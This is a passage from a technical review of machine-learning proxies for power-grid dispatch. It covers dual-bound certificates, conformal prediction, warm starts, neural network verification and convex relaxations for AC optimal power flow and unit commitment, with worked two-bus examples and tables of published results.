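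The operator can reduce the risk by starting the solver and the proxy at the same time and stopping the solver if the certificate passes. A rejection then causes no delay. This uses more computing power, but the extra is minor for a single case. If the solver would miss the deadline even with an immediate start, as on the French grid, the operator still needs a plan for using a dispatch without a satisfactory certificate.

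### Do rejections come at the worst times?

The rejection rate could be low on average but high in the hours when the grid is under stress. Klamkin and colleagues deliberately included cases with very high demand in their tests but don't break down the results by demand level. There are good reasons to expect rejections to cluster somewhat in those hours.

One reason is that prices jump when a line fills up, while a neural network is a continuous function and tends to smooth out the jump. On the two-bus grid, the price at B is $20 when demand is below 100 MW and $50 when it is above. Suppose a network predicts $20 at A and $35 at B throughout the range from 90 to 110 MW:

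| Demand | Minimum cost | Bound with $35 at B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 MW | $1,800 | $1,650 | 9.1% |
| 100 MW | $2,000 | $2,000 | 0% |
| 110 MW | $2,500 | $2,350 | 6.4% |

At exactly 100 MW, every price at B from $20 to $50 gives a perfect bound. On either side of 100 MW, the smoothed price causes even an optimal dispatch to be rejected. Price jumps like this are likely to be more frequent when demand is high, because more lines are close to their limits. They can also be much larger, because an unavoidable overload can raise the weight on a line to as much as the penalty M.

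Consecutive runs also have similar data, so if the operator rejects one proposal, the next one will probably fail too. At a rejection rate of 0.02%, a market with 288 runs a day would have one rejection every 17 days on average, but it might go several months without any and then have a whole afternoon of them during a heat wave. The operator therefore can't reduce the fallback solver's capacity in proportion to the average rejection rate.

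In a risk study, clustering of rejections affects computing time more than the quality of the results, because the solver would then handle the stressed scenarios exactly, and those matter most to the operator. But if 10% of the scenarios in a heat-wave study failed the check, the speedup on the largest grid would fall to a factor of about 10. It would help if researchers reported rejection rates by demand level and the longest run of rejections over a simulated year.

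### Using a dispatch that misses the tolerance

A rejected proposal can still be good. If it has passed the feasibility checks, the operator can send it to the plants without violating any limit in the model. The duality gap is still an upper bound on the proposal's extra cost, even when it exceeds the tolerance. For the proposal of 98 MW and 52 MW, the gap is $160 an hour, so using it for five minutes wastes at most about $13. If the deadline arrives before the solver finishes, using such a proposal is usually better than having no new dispatch.

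Before starting the solver, the operator can try other prices and keep the highest bound. If the last solver run gave prices of $20 and $50, those prices would raise the bound on the two-bus grid to $4,500 and reduce the proposal's gap to 1.3%.

The operator can also improve the predicted prices directly. At a price of $48, plant B would produce nothing, because its cost is $50. The line can bring in only 100 MW, so bus B would be 50 MW short. The price at B is therefore too low, and the operator should raise it. Repeating such adjustments can close the part of the gap that comes from the prices, but it can't fix an expensive dispatch, so some cases still need the solver.

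### A tighter gap with a statistical guarantee

*Tightening Optimality Gap with Confidence Through Conformal Prediction* (Li, Klamkin and colleagues, 2025) gives a smaller gap but a weaker guarantee. The minimum cost always lies between the bound and the dispatch's cost, often in a part of that interval that can be predicted from solved examples.

Suppose that in nine out of ten solved cases, the true minimum was at least 2% above the predicted bound. The operator could raise the bound of $4,400 by 2% to $4,488. This would reduce the gap from 3.6% to 1.6%, so the proposal would pass a 2% test. The result is correct here because the true minimum is $4,500. But in about one case in ten, the raised bound would exceed the true minimum.

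Conformal prediction makes this reasoning rigorous. Li and colleagues first use training cases to estimate how far the minimum usually lies from either end of the interval. They use these estimates to form four candidate intervals, then widen or narrow each one until it contains the minimum in 90% of a separate set of solved cases. They keep the type of interval that is narrowest on average and cut off any part outside the original interval. If a new case comes from the same distribution as the solved ones, its interval contains the minimum with probability close to 90%. Choosing among four candidates weakens the guarantee by about one percentage point with 10,000 solved cases.

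They tested the method on economic dispatch with a target of 90%:

| Grid | Average width of the certain interval | Average width of the 90% interval | Share of test cases covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 buses | 0.41% | 0.19% | 90.3% |
| 118 buses | 0.28% | 0.10% | 90.0% |
| 1,354 buses | 3.95% | 1.04% | 89.7% |

The gain is largest on the 1,354-bus grid, where the original bounds were loose. Results there varied a lot between repeated runs, with a standard deviation about as large as the average width.

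The 90% is an average over all cases, and coverage can be much lower for some groups. In an earlier version of the method, the intervals contained the minimum in only about half of the cases whose original bounds were tightest. The method narrowed all intervals by a similar amount, which was too much for those that were already short. Li and colleagues fixed this by setting a minimum width and leaving shorter intervals unchanged. A similar problem could arise in stressed hours if they are rare among the solved cases and the dual proxy behaves differently in them.

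Whether a statistical guarantee is sufficient depends on its use. *Neural Dual Bounds* (2026), which trains networks to bound the most probable configuration of a probabilistic model, requires bounds that are always valid. A search algorithm uses such bounds to discard options permanently, so a bound that is occasionally wrong can discard the best one. An operator deciding which of 10,000 scenarios deserve more solver time can tolerate some errors, but a method that is wrong in one case out of ten can't support a market rule that every dispatch must be within 2% of the minimum cost.

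### Giving the solver a better start

With a warm start, the operator always runs the solver but starts it from a prediction. The final answer has all the usual evidence from the solver, and no proposal is rejected. But the speedup is much smaller, because even a well-started solver has to do some work on every case. Klamkin and colleagues cite earlier results with speedups of 2 to 25 times.

Predicting only the dispatch may not help at all. Suri, Hilmarsson and Bose (2026), in *WARP*, studied warm starts for AC OPF on a 118-bus grid with IPOPT, a widely used interior-point solver. They gave it parts of the exact solution to see which information is useful, and averaged over 50 test cases:

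| Starting information | Average iterations |
|---|---|
| Solver's default, halfway between the limits | 22.6 |
| Optimal dispatch and voltages | 23.7 |
| The same, plus the weights of the equations | 12.4 |
| The same, plus the weights of the limits | 4.7 |
| The same, plus the barrier parameter | 3.3 |
| Network's prediction of all of these | 5.4 |

Starting from the exact optimum without dual variables was slightly worse than the default start. In another setup, the solver failed to converge within 50 iterations. This happens because interior-point methods stay strictly inside the limits and approach them gradually, keeping the product of slack and weight about equal for all limits. The solver shrinks this product, called the barrier parameter, toward zero. At the optimum, the binding limits have no slack, so a solver that starts there begins on the edge of the region it is supposed to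 stay inside.

Suri and colleagues also explain why earlier papers reported that predicting the dispatch and voltages alone reduced iterations by 30% to 46%. Those papers compared their predictions with a flat start, which sets all voltages to their nominal values and is a worse starting point than the solver's default. When Suri and colleagues used another solver, PIPS, none of the methods they tried took fewer iterations than its default start.

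The network also predicts the dual variables, which reduces the iterations by 76%. When trained to predict only the dispatch and voltages, the same network still needed 21.1 iterations. IPM-LSTM needed even fewer iterations, 4.3, but it works for only one grid layout, while the first network can handle line outages. These results are for a small grid, and the total time falls by a smaller percentage than the iterations if prediction and setup take long.

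Dual variables are therefore useful for a warm start as well as for a certificate. For a certificate, they must satisfy the dual constraints exactly, which the completion formula ensures. They can violate those constraints in a warm start because the solver corrects the violations.

### A network built from a solver's steps

Chehade and Zhu (2026), in *Loop-OPF*, take a different approach and build the network out of the steps of an optimization algorithm. Each layer performs one iteration of the primal-dual hybrid gradient method. For linear costs, an iteration essentially does this, with small step sizes σ and τ:

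```
system price    λ   ← λ + σ (total demand − total output)
line weight     w_l ← max(0, w_l + σ (flow on l − limit of l))
output          p_g ← p_g + τ (price at g − cost of g), kept within limits
```

The system price rises if there is too little power. Each line has a weight for each direction, which rises if the flow in that direction exceeds the limit. The system price and line weights determine the price at each bus, as in the dual proxy. A generator increases its output if the price at its bus is above its cost.

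If an iteration changes nothing, total output must equal demand, because otherwise the price would move. No line is overloaded, and any line with spare capacity has zero weight. Every generator either has a marginal cost equal to its price or is at a limit. These are the KKT conditions, so the dispatch is optimal. Chehade and Zhu prove this for DC OPF with any convex cost. The result holds whatever the network has learned, because learning changes only the step sizes.

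The proof assumes that the iterations converge but doesn't show how many are needed. Chehade and Zhu train the step sizes to speed up convergence, keeping them in a range known to favor it. In their tests, each grid's model learned only two numbers. Training roughly halved the number of iterations on the three congested grids, for example from 4,096 to 2,048 on the 9,241-bus grid, but made no visible difference on an uncongested one.

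Some violations remain after a limited number of iterations. On the 1,354-bus grid, the worst overload averaged 4.09 MW after 2,400 iterations and 0.004 MW after 10,000. The operator therefore has to run the usual feasibility checks and may need to repair the dispatch. But the operator can stop at any time and continue later if the result isn't good enough.

Loop-OPF is slow for a single dispatch. An iteration takes 1.55 to 1.95 milliseconds on the three smaller grids, so 4,096 iterations on the 1,354-bus grid take at least 6 seconds. Van Hentenryck reports that Gurobi solves an economic dispatch of that size in 0.06 seconds, although his problem and hardware are somewhat different. Loop-OPF therefore hasn't yet shown a speed advantage on DC OPF, which is the main reason to use a learned model. Solving many cases at once on a GPU might reduce the time per case.

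Loop-OPF's main strength is adapting to changes in the grid. It takes line data, generator limits and demands as inputs at every iteration, so it works after an outage without retraining. For outages that didn't occur in training, its average worst overload was at most 1.6% of a line's rating, compared with up to 17.6% for two models that also received the new network layout. In a 300-bus test with 32 possible line outages, Loop-OPF's dispatches satisfied all limits before and after every outage in all 2,000 cases. Two other models achieved this in 1.4% and 15.7% of cases before their dispatches were repaired.

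Chehade and Zhu measure the cost gap against a conventional solver's solution, which an operator wouldn't have for a new case. But each iteration also produces a price and line weights, which the operator could complete into a dual bound with the same kind of formula that a dual proxy uses. If the cost of the repaired dispatch is within the tolerance of that bound, the operator can stop the iterations early and still have a proof. The same steps could start from the predictions of a primal and a dual proxy. A rejected proposal would then need only a few corrections instead of a full solve, though the number needed on a large grid is an open question.

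## Can the model be verified once, before use?

A duality gap applies to only one dispatch, so the operator must compute a new one each time the model runs. The alternative is to prove a limit on the trained model's errors before anyone uses it. The limit holds for every input in a chosen set, such as all combinations of loads between 60% and 100% of their maximum. Researchers call this neural network verification. If the proven limit is small enough, the operator can use the model's answers for those inputs without checking each one.

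Testing can't provide such a limit, because the model's worst possible error may be larger than the worst error found in even a million test cases.

### A proxy with one neuron

Most of the networks that researchers have verified for dispatch use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a proxy for the two-bus grid has a single ReLU, and demand d at bus B can be anything from 50 to 150 MW:

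```
z   = max(0, d − 85)
p_B = 0.8 z
p_A = d − 0.8 z
```

At 150 MW, this gives the familiar proposal of 98 MW and 52 MW, which costs $60 an hour too much. Other demands are worse:

| Demand | Proxy's dispatch (A, B) | Cheapest dispatch (A, B) | Cost gap per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 MW | 80 MW, 0 MW | 80 MW, 0 MW | $0 |
| 100 MW | 88 MW, 12 MW | 100 MW, 0 MW | $360 (18%) |
| 120 MW | 92 MW, 28 MW | 100 MW, 20 MW | $240 (8%) |
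| 150 MW | 98 MW, 52 MW | 100 MW, 50 MW | $60 (1.3%) |

The proxy starts using the expensive plant at 85 MW, although the line isn't full until 100 MW. A few dozen tests would be enough to find this error with one load, but no practical number of tests can cover the combinations of hundreds of loads.

### Searching all inputs at once

An optimization solver can search the whole range if the network is written as linear constraints. The ReLU isn't linear, but a yes-or-no variable b can represent it. Its input, x = d − 85, lies between −35 and 65, so these constraints are equivalent to z = max(0, x):

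```
z ≥ 0        z ≤ 65 b
z ≥ x        z ≤ x + 35 (1 − b)        b = 0 or 1
```

If b is 0, the first line forces z to be zero, and since z ≥ x, x can't be positive. If b is 1, the second line forces z to equal x, and since z ≥ 0, x can't be negative.

The solver then treats the demand as a variable and maximizes the cost gap, which here is 24z − 30 max(0, d − 100). The first term is the extra cost of using plant B, and the second is the part that no dispatch can avoid. The search is called branch and bound:

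1. Let b take any value from 0 to 1. This gives a linear program with a maximum of $780, so no demand has a larger gap.
2. Run the actual proxy at the demand the linear program chose, 100 MW. The gap is $360, so the worst case lies between $360 and $780.
3. Split the problem in two. With b = 0, the proxy doesn't use plant B and the gap is zero. With b = 1, the maximum is $360.
4. The upper and lower limits are now equal, so the worst gap is exactly $360.

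A network with 150 neurons has 2^150, or about 10^45, combinations of yes and no. The solver can rule out most of them in large groups, but only if the limits on each neuron's input (−35 and 65 here) are tight. Loose limits make the first step's estimate too high, so the solver has to split many more times.

### Worst cases far beyond the test data

Venzke, Qu and colleagues introduced this approach for dispatch in *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020). They trained networks with three layers of 50 neurons to solve DC OPF on seven grids of 9 to 300 buses, letting each load vary between 60% and 100% of its maximum. On the 118-bus grid, the largest line overload averaged 1.35 MW over the test cases and reached 15.6 MW in the worst of 100,000 samples. The solver found an input that causes an overload of 511 MW, 33 times the sampled maximum, and proved that no other input causes a larger one.

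Such inputs lie at the edge of the input set, so random samples miss them. If a large overload requires 30 particular loads to be in the outermost tenth of their ranges, a random sample that draws each load independently has a 1 in 10^30 chance of hitting it. Training on a wider range than the operator will use therefore helps. On three grids, narrowing the input range from 60–100% to 68–92% after training cut every worst case to less than a fifth.

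On the 57-bus grid, Venzke and colleagues proved that no input in the set causes a line overload, so an operator could skip the line check for that model. But a shortcut weakens these proofs. To save time, the team took every neuron that had been always on or always off in the data, more than half of the total, and fixed it in that state. The search therefore leaves out any untested input that would switch one of those neurons.

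Nellikkath, Chatzivasileiadis and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Exact Verification of Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Optimal Power Flow*, applied the method to larger grids. The table gives the imbalance between generation and demand as a percentage of maximum load. A range means that the solver hadn't found the exact worst case after five hours:

| Grid | Average in test cases | Worst in the dataset | Worst over all inputs |
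|---|---|---|---|
| 300 buses | 0.23% | 6.2% | 14.4% |
| 793 buses | 0.27% | 8.7% | 29.7% to 61.8% |
| 1,354 buses | 0.16% | 24.5% | 24.7% |
| 2,869 buses | 0.21% | 11.9% | 23.0% to 77.8% |

The average is a poor guide to the worst case. The 1,354-bus model has the lowest average, but its worst case is more than 150 times that average. Grid size isn't a reliable guide to how hard the proof is either, since the proof took 147 seconds for that model and over two hours for the 300-bus model.

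A repair layer would remove these imbalances, but line overloads are harder to avoid. On the 2,869-bus grid, the worst overload was between 42% and 124% of the line's capacity.

Much of the progress came from a specialized verifier called α,β-CROWN, which Nellikkath and colleagues used to tighten the limits on each neuron. As Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, it calculates guaranteed bounds on a network's output over a set of inputs, then repeatedly splits the set and discards the parts whose bounds are good enough. It can also check all line limits in one run if a few ReLU layers are added to compute the largest overload on the grid. This works because the larger of two overloads a and b equals a + max(0, b − a). *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* reports that this approach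 can be more than 100 times faster than Gurobi.

### Finding the largest cost gap

The worst cost gap is harder to find than the worst violation because it involves two nested optimization problems:

```
maximize over x:    cost of the proxy's dispatch at x − minimum cost at x
```

The minimum cost depends on the input x, and finding it is itself an optimization problem. Venzke and colleagues replaced this inner problem with its KKT conditions, which requires another yes-or-no variable for each inequality to choose whether its weight or its slack is zero. On the 118-bus grid, they proved a worst gap of 1.6%, compared with 0.2% in the data. On the 162-bus and 300-bus grids, the solver didn't finish within three hours.

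In *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (2024), Chen, Zhao and colleagues drop the inner minimization and let the solver compare the proxy with any feasible dispatch y:

```
maximize over x and y:    cost of the proxy's dispatch at x − cost of y
subject to:               y is feasible at x
```

This doesn't change the result. If the solver's best answer contained a dispatch y that wasn't the cheapest at x, replacing y with a cheaper feasible dispatch would make the difference larger, so the answer couldn't have been the best one. For example, at a demand of 100 MW on the two-bus grid, comparing the proxy with a dispatch of 90 MW and 10 MW gives a difference of only $60. The solver instead selects the dispatch of 100 MW and 0 MW, which gives the true gap of $360.

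The proof doesn't require the dispatch problem to be linear or even convex, so the method also works for problems with yes-or-no decisions. For DC OPF, the method reduced the number of yes-or-no variables from 7,281 to 1,353 on the 1,354-bus grid.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues tested proxies with built-in repairs, so every dispatch was balanced and within generator limits. All loads could rise or fall together by a set percentage, and each could vary by a further 5% on its own:

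| Grid | System-wide load variation | Solver time | Worst cost gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 buses | ±20% | 59 seconds | $69,109 |
| 300 buses | ±2% | 421 seconds | $572,464 |
| 300 buses | ±5% | 10,508 seconds | $651,164 |
| 1,354 buses | None | Over 6 hours | $0.38 million to $26 million |
| 1,354 buses | ±20% | Over 6 hours | $0.58 million to $236 million |

The compact version was usually faster than the KKT version, which needed 17,585 seconds for the 300-bus case with 5% variation. But the compact version didn't solve any 1,354-bus case within six hours. In the widest of these cases, the upper limit is about 400 times the lower limit, so an operator would learn almost nothing from the result. The amounts also include penalties for overloaded lines, which makes it hard to tell how much fuel a proxy might waste.

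The lower limits on the 1,354-bus grid came mainly from gradient attacks. An attack starts from one set of loads, calculates how the gap changes with each load, and adjusts the loads to increase the gap while keeping them inside the input set. These attacks took 32 to 86 seconds and found inputs with larger gaps than the solver had found in six hours from its standard starting point.

Attacks can also miss the worst case by a wide margin. On the 118-bus grid with 20% variation, an attack found a gap of $6,049 when the true worst gap was $69,109. On the 300-bus grid with 1% variation, an attack came within 0.4% of the true worst gap in seven seconds. An operator can reject a model if an attack succeeds, but shouldn't approve one just because an attack failed.

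### Training against the worst case

Giraud and colleagues (2025) measure the worst case and also reduce it during training. A full search would take too long to repeat at every training step, so they use a quicker method that encloses each ReLU between two straight lines and carries the lines through the network. On the two-bus grid, the upper line runs from zero at a demand of 50 MW to 65 at 150 MW, the same simplification that gave the $780 limit. The method gives a loose but guaranteed limit on the worst violation, which ordinary gradient training can lower.

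They applied this to AC OPF on grids of 57 to 793 buses, with two kinds of network:

| | Network predicts all voltages | Network predicts set-points, then a power flow |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup over a conventional solver | 6,780 to 60,397 | 40 to 140 |
| Power balance at each bus | Approximate | Exact once the power flow converges |
| Violations with a proven limit | Generator output, voltages and line currents | Generators' active power and voltage only |

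The power flow accounts for the large difference in speed and also prevents the proof, because an iterative solver has no fixed formula to carry the lines through. The faster network therefore has more complete guarantees but less exact physics. Both speedups are relative to PyPower and would be smaller against a faster conventional solver.

Here is the effect of the new training on the voltage-predicting network for the 793-bus grid, in per unit:

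| Violation | Worst of 5,000 tests, ordinary training | Worst of 5,000 tests, new training | Proven limit, ordinary training | Proven limit, new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active power of a generator | 0.75 | 0.76 | 3,820 | 4.66 |
| Reactive power of a generator | 0.39 | 0.54 | 3,559 | 6.72 |
| Voltage magnitude | 0.01 | 0.05 | 53.0 | 0.35 |

The proven limits fell by a factor of 150 to 820, but the violations in the tests stayed the same or grew. A voltage error of 53 times the nominal value is unrealistic, so most of the original limit probably came from loose bounds and a search that stopped after 300 seconds. The training seems to have made the network much easier to analyze, but that doesn't necessarily make it safer. The share of active demand that the network matched bus by bus also fell, from 89.5% to 84.9%.

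The new limits are still too large for an operator to rely on. A voltage could be 0.35 per unit outside its permitted range, but standard test grids typically allow only about 0.06 on either side of nominal. Generator violations matter less because the operator can clip set-points, although clipping would disturb the power balance. The proofs don't limit the imbalance at buses without a plant, which is where voltage-predicting models tend to fail. The best result was on the 57-bus grid, where Giraud and colleagues proved that no input in the set overloads a line.

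### Work in 2026

Smaller networks should be easier to verify because they have fewer neurons to split. Khandelwal and colleagues start with a small network, add ten neurons per layer at a time, and stop when accuracy no longer improves. Their 118-bus AC OPF model needed two layers of 50 neurons, while the models they compared it with had two layers of 472. They argue that the smaller size makes verification practical, but they didn't run a verifier.

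*Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model* (Parker, 2026) attacks a much larger network, with about 7.5 million parameters, that predicts AC power flow on a 14-bus grid. An optimization solver found inputs for which the predicted reactive power was wrong by up to 3.7 per unit. In a second test, the solver looked for the smallest change to a training example that would make the network predict an acceptable voltage when the true voltage was at or below 0.90, under the limit of 0.94. It succeeded in 64 of 90 attempts, usually by changing only one or two inputs. Many of these changes moved a generator's voltage close to its lower limit, so the weak points were again near the edge of the input set. The search is local, so worse inputs may exist.

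*Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (2026) reports medians, 95th percentiles and maxima for each type of violation. These figures describe only the cases tested.

Verifiers have also improved, and α,β-CROWN won the 2026 edition of the field's annual competition. However, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call verification an open problem. Under the competition's rules, a tool that reports a violation must supply an input that causes it, which the organizers can check by running the network, but a tool that reports no violation supplies nothing as easy to check. The organizers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one. An operator who relies on a proof that a model is safe therefore also relies on the verifier's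 code being correct.

### A guarantee in advance or a check of each answer

Klamkin and colleagues object that verification takes a lot of computation and leads to "overly pessimistic conclusions", because a model can be excellent in practice and still have a terrible worst case. Part of this pessimism comes from the input set. If each load can vary independently from 60% to 100%, the set includes cases in which neighboring towns are at opposite extremes, which may never happen. Giraud and colleagues trained on correlated loads but verified over the whole range, so their limits cover many combinations unlike anything in the training data.

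A more realistic set would exclude such cases, as Chen, Zhao and colleagues do in part by moving all loads together. But a narrower set also leaves out more of the unusual days on which an operator most needs a guarantee. The rarity of a bad case is less reassuring if the inputs include offer prices, because plant owners choose those and could look for combinations that the model handles badly.

The guarantee applies only to inputs within the set. The one-neuron proxy never overloads the line at demands up to 150 MW, but at 170 MW it would send 102 MW over a line that can carry 100 MW. The operator can easily check each load against its permitted range, but needs a fallback solver for cases where any load falls outside its range.

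A guarantee also applies only to one set of model weights and one version of the grid. If an operator trains new models every night, as in the system that replicated MISO's market, a six-hour proof for each model is impractical. Even without retraining, a line outage changes the flows and invalidates a proof about overloads.

Verification's main advantage is that the operator knows the limit before using the model. Within the input set, no answer is rejected, and the operator doesn't have to wait for a solver or use a second network to predict prices. A proof of zero overloads on a small grid is therefore useful when a decision can't wait, or when the proxy is part of a larger calculation that leaves no time to check each answer.

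For ordinary dispatch, checking each answer is currently the better choice. The operator sets the tolerance instead of accepting whatever limit the proof gives, and a rare bad answer doesn't disqualify the model. The accept-or-solve method already works on a 9,241-bus grid, while six hours of verification couldn't determine the worst case on a 1,354-bus grid. Gradient attacks are still worth running before deployment, because a minute of computing can reveal inputs that the model handles badly, and engineers can add those to the training data.

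## How strong are the certificates for AC networks and for on/off decisions?

In a linear dispatch problem, the best prices give a lower bound equal to the minimum cost. This guarantee fails for AC networks, whose equations are non-convex, and for unit commitment, which has yes-or-no variables. An operator can still bound the cost using a relaxation, but even the best prices then give a bound no higher than the relaxation's minimum, which may be far below the true minimum.

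A small change to the two-bus grid is enough to cause this. Suppose plant B must produce at least 60 MW whenever it is on, and let b be 1 if it is on and 0 if it is off:

```
minimize    20 p_A + 50 p_B
subject to  p_A + p_B = 150
            0 ≤ p_A ≤ 100          plant A, limited by the line
            60 b ≤ p_B ≤ 200 b     plant B
            b = 0 or 1
```

The line can't carry the whole demand, so plant B has to run. Its minimum of 60 MW leaves 90 MW for plant A, and the cheapest dispatch costs $4,800. The usual relaxation lets b take any value from 0 to 1. At b = 0.5, plant B may produce 50 MW, which restores the earlier optimum of $4,500. No set of prices for this relaxation can prove a bound above $4,500.

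Now suppose a proxy proposes 88 MW at A and 62 MW at B for $4,860, and a dual proxy predicts prices of $20 and $48, which give a bound of $4,400. The certified gap is the sum of three errors:

| Source of error | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| The dispatch isn't the cheapest | 4,860 − 4,800 | $60 |
| The relaxation is easier than the real problem | 4,800 − 4,500 | $300 |
| The predicted prices aren't the best ones | 4,500 − 4,400 | $100 |
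| Certified gap | 4,860 − 4,400 | $460 |

The operator would calculate a gap of 10.5% for a dispatch that is only 1.3% too expensive. More training can reduce the $60 and the $100, but reducing the $300 requires a stronger relaxation or a search over b.

### Relaxing the AC equations

The AC equations multiply voltages by each other and by sines and cosines. Rafiei and Chevalier (2026), in *Activate the Dual Cones*, use a relaxation that Jabr developed in 2006. It starts by giving the products names of their own:

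```
w_i  = V_i²
c_ij = V_i V_j cos(θ_i − θ_j)
s_ij = V_i V_j sin(θ_i − θ_j)
```

Every power flow is a linear expression in w, c and s, so the power balance at each bus is linear too. The voltage limits become limits on w. All the difficulty moves into two conditions on each line:

```
c_ij² + s_ij² = w_i w_j
θ_i − θ_j = arctan(s_ij / c_ij)
```

The relaxation replaces the equals sign in the first line with ≤ and drops the angle condition. The points with c² + s² ≤ w_i w_j form a rotated second-order cone, which is convex. A solver can therefore find the relaxation's global minimum, and any feasible point of its dual gives a lower bound on the AC cost.

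Both changes allow points that are physically impossible. When the two-bus line carries 98 MW at nominal voltages, s is 0.098 and the exact equations require c to be 0.9952, so each end of the line draws 4.8 megavars. The relaxation also accepts c = 0.98, at which each end draws 20 megavars. A relaxed line can therefore absorb extra reactive power whenever that helps satisfy a voltage limit.

On networks with loops, dropping the angle condition can put the relaxation's minimum cost well below the true minimum. In one example, three buses are joined in a triangle by identical lines of 100 MW each. A plant at bus 1 ($20 per MWh) and another at bus 2 ($50 per MWh) serve 200 MW of demand at bus 2. Two thirds of the power from bus 1 flows over the direct line and one third flows through bus 3, so the direct line is full when bus 1 delivers 150 MW. Without the angle condition, each route can carry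 100 MW, so bus 1 can supply all the demand. Ignoring losses and reactive power, the true minimum cost is $5,500 an hour and the relaxation's is $4,000, which is 27% lower.

The semidefinite relaxation is stronger because it connects the lines around a loop. It collects the products of all pairs of voltages in a single matrix W. If the products come from actual voltages, W has no negative eigenvalue and has rank one. The relaxation keeps only the eigenvalue condition. For two buses, this condition is the same as c² + s² ≤ w_i w_j. The second-order cone relaxation therefore imposes it only on the two-by-two block of W for each line, while the semidefinite relaxation imposes it on the whole matrix. In the triangle, if no line absorbs more power than physics allows, the whole-matrix condition forces the angles to add up to zero around the loop, which rules out sending 100 MW each way.

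This strength requires more computing time. Oustry, D'Ambrosio and colleagues (2022) write in *Certified and accurate SDP bounds for the ACOPF problem* that a full matrix becomes intractable beyond roughly 1,000 buses. Solvers therefore split it into many small overlapping blocks, which doesn't change the relaxation's minimum. Oustry and colleagues cite a team that solved cases with up to 82,000 buses this way in a few hours, which is too slow for an operator who has five minutes.

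### Learned bounds for AC networks

A dual conic proxy is a network that predicts a feasible point of a relaxation's dual. Qiu, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck built one for the second-order cone relaxation in 2024 and another for the semidefinite relaxation in *Dual Conic Proxy for Semidefinite Relaxation of AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025). The 2025 network predicts prices for active and reactive power at every bus and some of the weights on the line limits. Closed-form completion, as for economic dispatch, then gives nearly all the remaining variables.

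The exception is a matrix that must have no negative eigenvalue. The proxy calculates the smallest eigenvalue and, if this is a negative number −δ, adds δ to every diagonal entry of the matrix. To keep the dual equations satisfied, it also adds δ to the weight on every bus's upper voltage limit, so a poor prediction in one part of the grid raises a weight at every bus. The bound is then valid, but it falls by δ times the sum of the squared voltage limits. With 300 buses and limits of 1.06, that sum is 337.

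Qiu and colleagues tested both proxies on variations of five standard grids. The table gives the average distance of each bound below the cost of the best known AC solution:

| Grid | Cone relaxation, solved exactly | Cone proxy | Semidefinite relaxation, solved exactly | Semidefinite proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 0.10% | 0.15% | 0.00% | 0.40% |
| 30 buses | 21.06% | 24.34% | 0.03% | 23.76% |
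| 118 buses | 0.84% | 2.11% | 0.04% | 0.71% |
| 300 buses | 2.01% | 5.58% | 0.37% | 5.69% |
| 500 buses | 0.10% | 0.38% | 0.00% | 0.23% |

On the 30-bus grid, the two proxies have about equally large errors. The cone proxy's error comes mostly from its relaxation, so training cannot reduce it below 21%. The semidefinite relaxation is almost exact there, and nearly all of the semidefinite proxy's 23.76% error comes from prediction. On the 118-bus grid, the semidefinite proxy's bound is better than the exact solution of the cone relaxation, so no cone proxy can match it.

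If a dispatch costs 0.5% more than the best known solution, the semidefinite proxy would certify a gap of about 1.2% on the 118-bus grid and 6.2% on the 300-bus grid. An operator with a 2% tolerance could use the proxy on the smaller grid but would reject nearly every dispatch on the larger one, even optimal ones. For comparison, the economic dispatch proxies of Klamkin and colleagues passed a 1% test almost every time on a 9,241-bus grid.

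Qiu and colleagues report that the semidefinite proxy is several orders of magnitude faster than the solver Mosek, but give no running times. They attribute the prediction errors to the larger number of outputs and the eigenvalue condition. Grid size alone doesn't explain the errors, since the 500-bus grid has one of the best bounds.

### Tightening a relaxation in advance

Engineers can also strengthen a relaxation in advance. *Strengthening AC Optimal Power Flow Relaxation through Offline Bound Tightening* (An, Crozier and Dey, 2026) uses linear constraints that enclose the AC equations. These constraints fit more closely when the ranges of c and s are narrower, so the method finds the smallest and largest value each variable can take within the relaxation, narrows the ranges, and repeats. It also approximately restores the angle condition by bounding the arctangent with planes above and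 below.

Each round of narrowing the ranges requires solving two optimization problems per variable. On 21 grids of up to 793 buses, the full procedure took an average of 43 minutes per case and left an average gap of 3.80%. An and colleagues then did this narrowing once for a range of demands and reused the results. Each new case took 9.4 seconds, and the average gap rose only to 4.32%.

The averages hide large differences between grids. On the 30-bus grid where the cone relaxation was 21% too low, the reused linear constraints left a gap of only 1.9%, probably because they include the angle condition. On the 118-bus grid, they left a gap of 17.7%, while the cone relaxation was within 1% in tests by Qiu and colleagues. Because all the bounds are valid, an operator can compute several and use the highest.

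### Bounds that remain valid despite solver errors

Solvers work with rounded numbers and stop when the constraints hold to within a tolerance, often one in a million. In a dispatch, this leaves a tiny mismatch that the operator can measure. But the proof of a dual bound requires the dual constraints to hold exactly, so the reported number may be slightly above the true minimum and therefore not a valid lower bound.

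Semidefinite relaxations are especially prone to this. Oustry and colleagues cite tests in which the academic solver SeDuMi failed on more than half of the cases and another solver often stopped with sizable errors in the dual constraints. They avoid the problem by rewriting the dual without constraints, so that any error in the old constraints lowers the objective by enough to keep the bound valid.

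One difficulty remains, since a computer can only approximate the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix. Oustry and colleagues use Gershgorin's theorem, which says that no eigenvalue of a matrix M is below

```
the smallest value over all rows i of:   M_ii − Σ |M_ij|     (sum over j ≠ i)
```

This estimate would be very loose for the original matrix, so they subtract an approximate factorization with known eigenvalues and apply the theorem to the small remainder. These steps use only basic arithmetic on fractions, which a computer can do without rounding. In their experiments, they also improved the dual variables that Mosek returned, which cut the optimality gap by more than half on ten grids.

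Rafiei and Chevalier take a similar precaution with the second-order cone relaxation. They prove that at the optimum, each group of dual variables lies exactly on the surface of its cone. For the voltage cones, the reason is complementary slackness. If the dual variables were strictly inside, the voltages at both ends of the line would have to be zero. A formula can therefore replace one variable in each group:

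```
d1 = |d|² / (2 d2 + ε)
```

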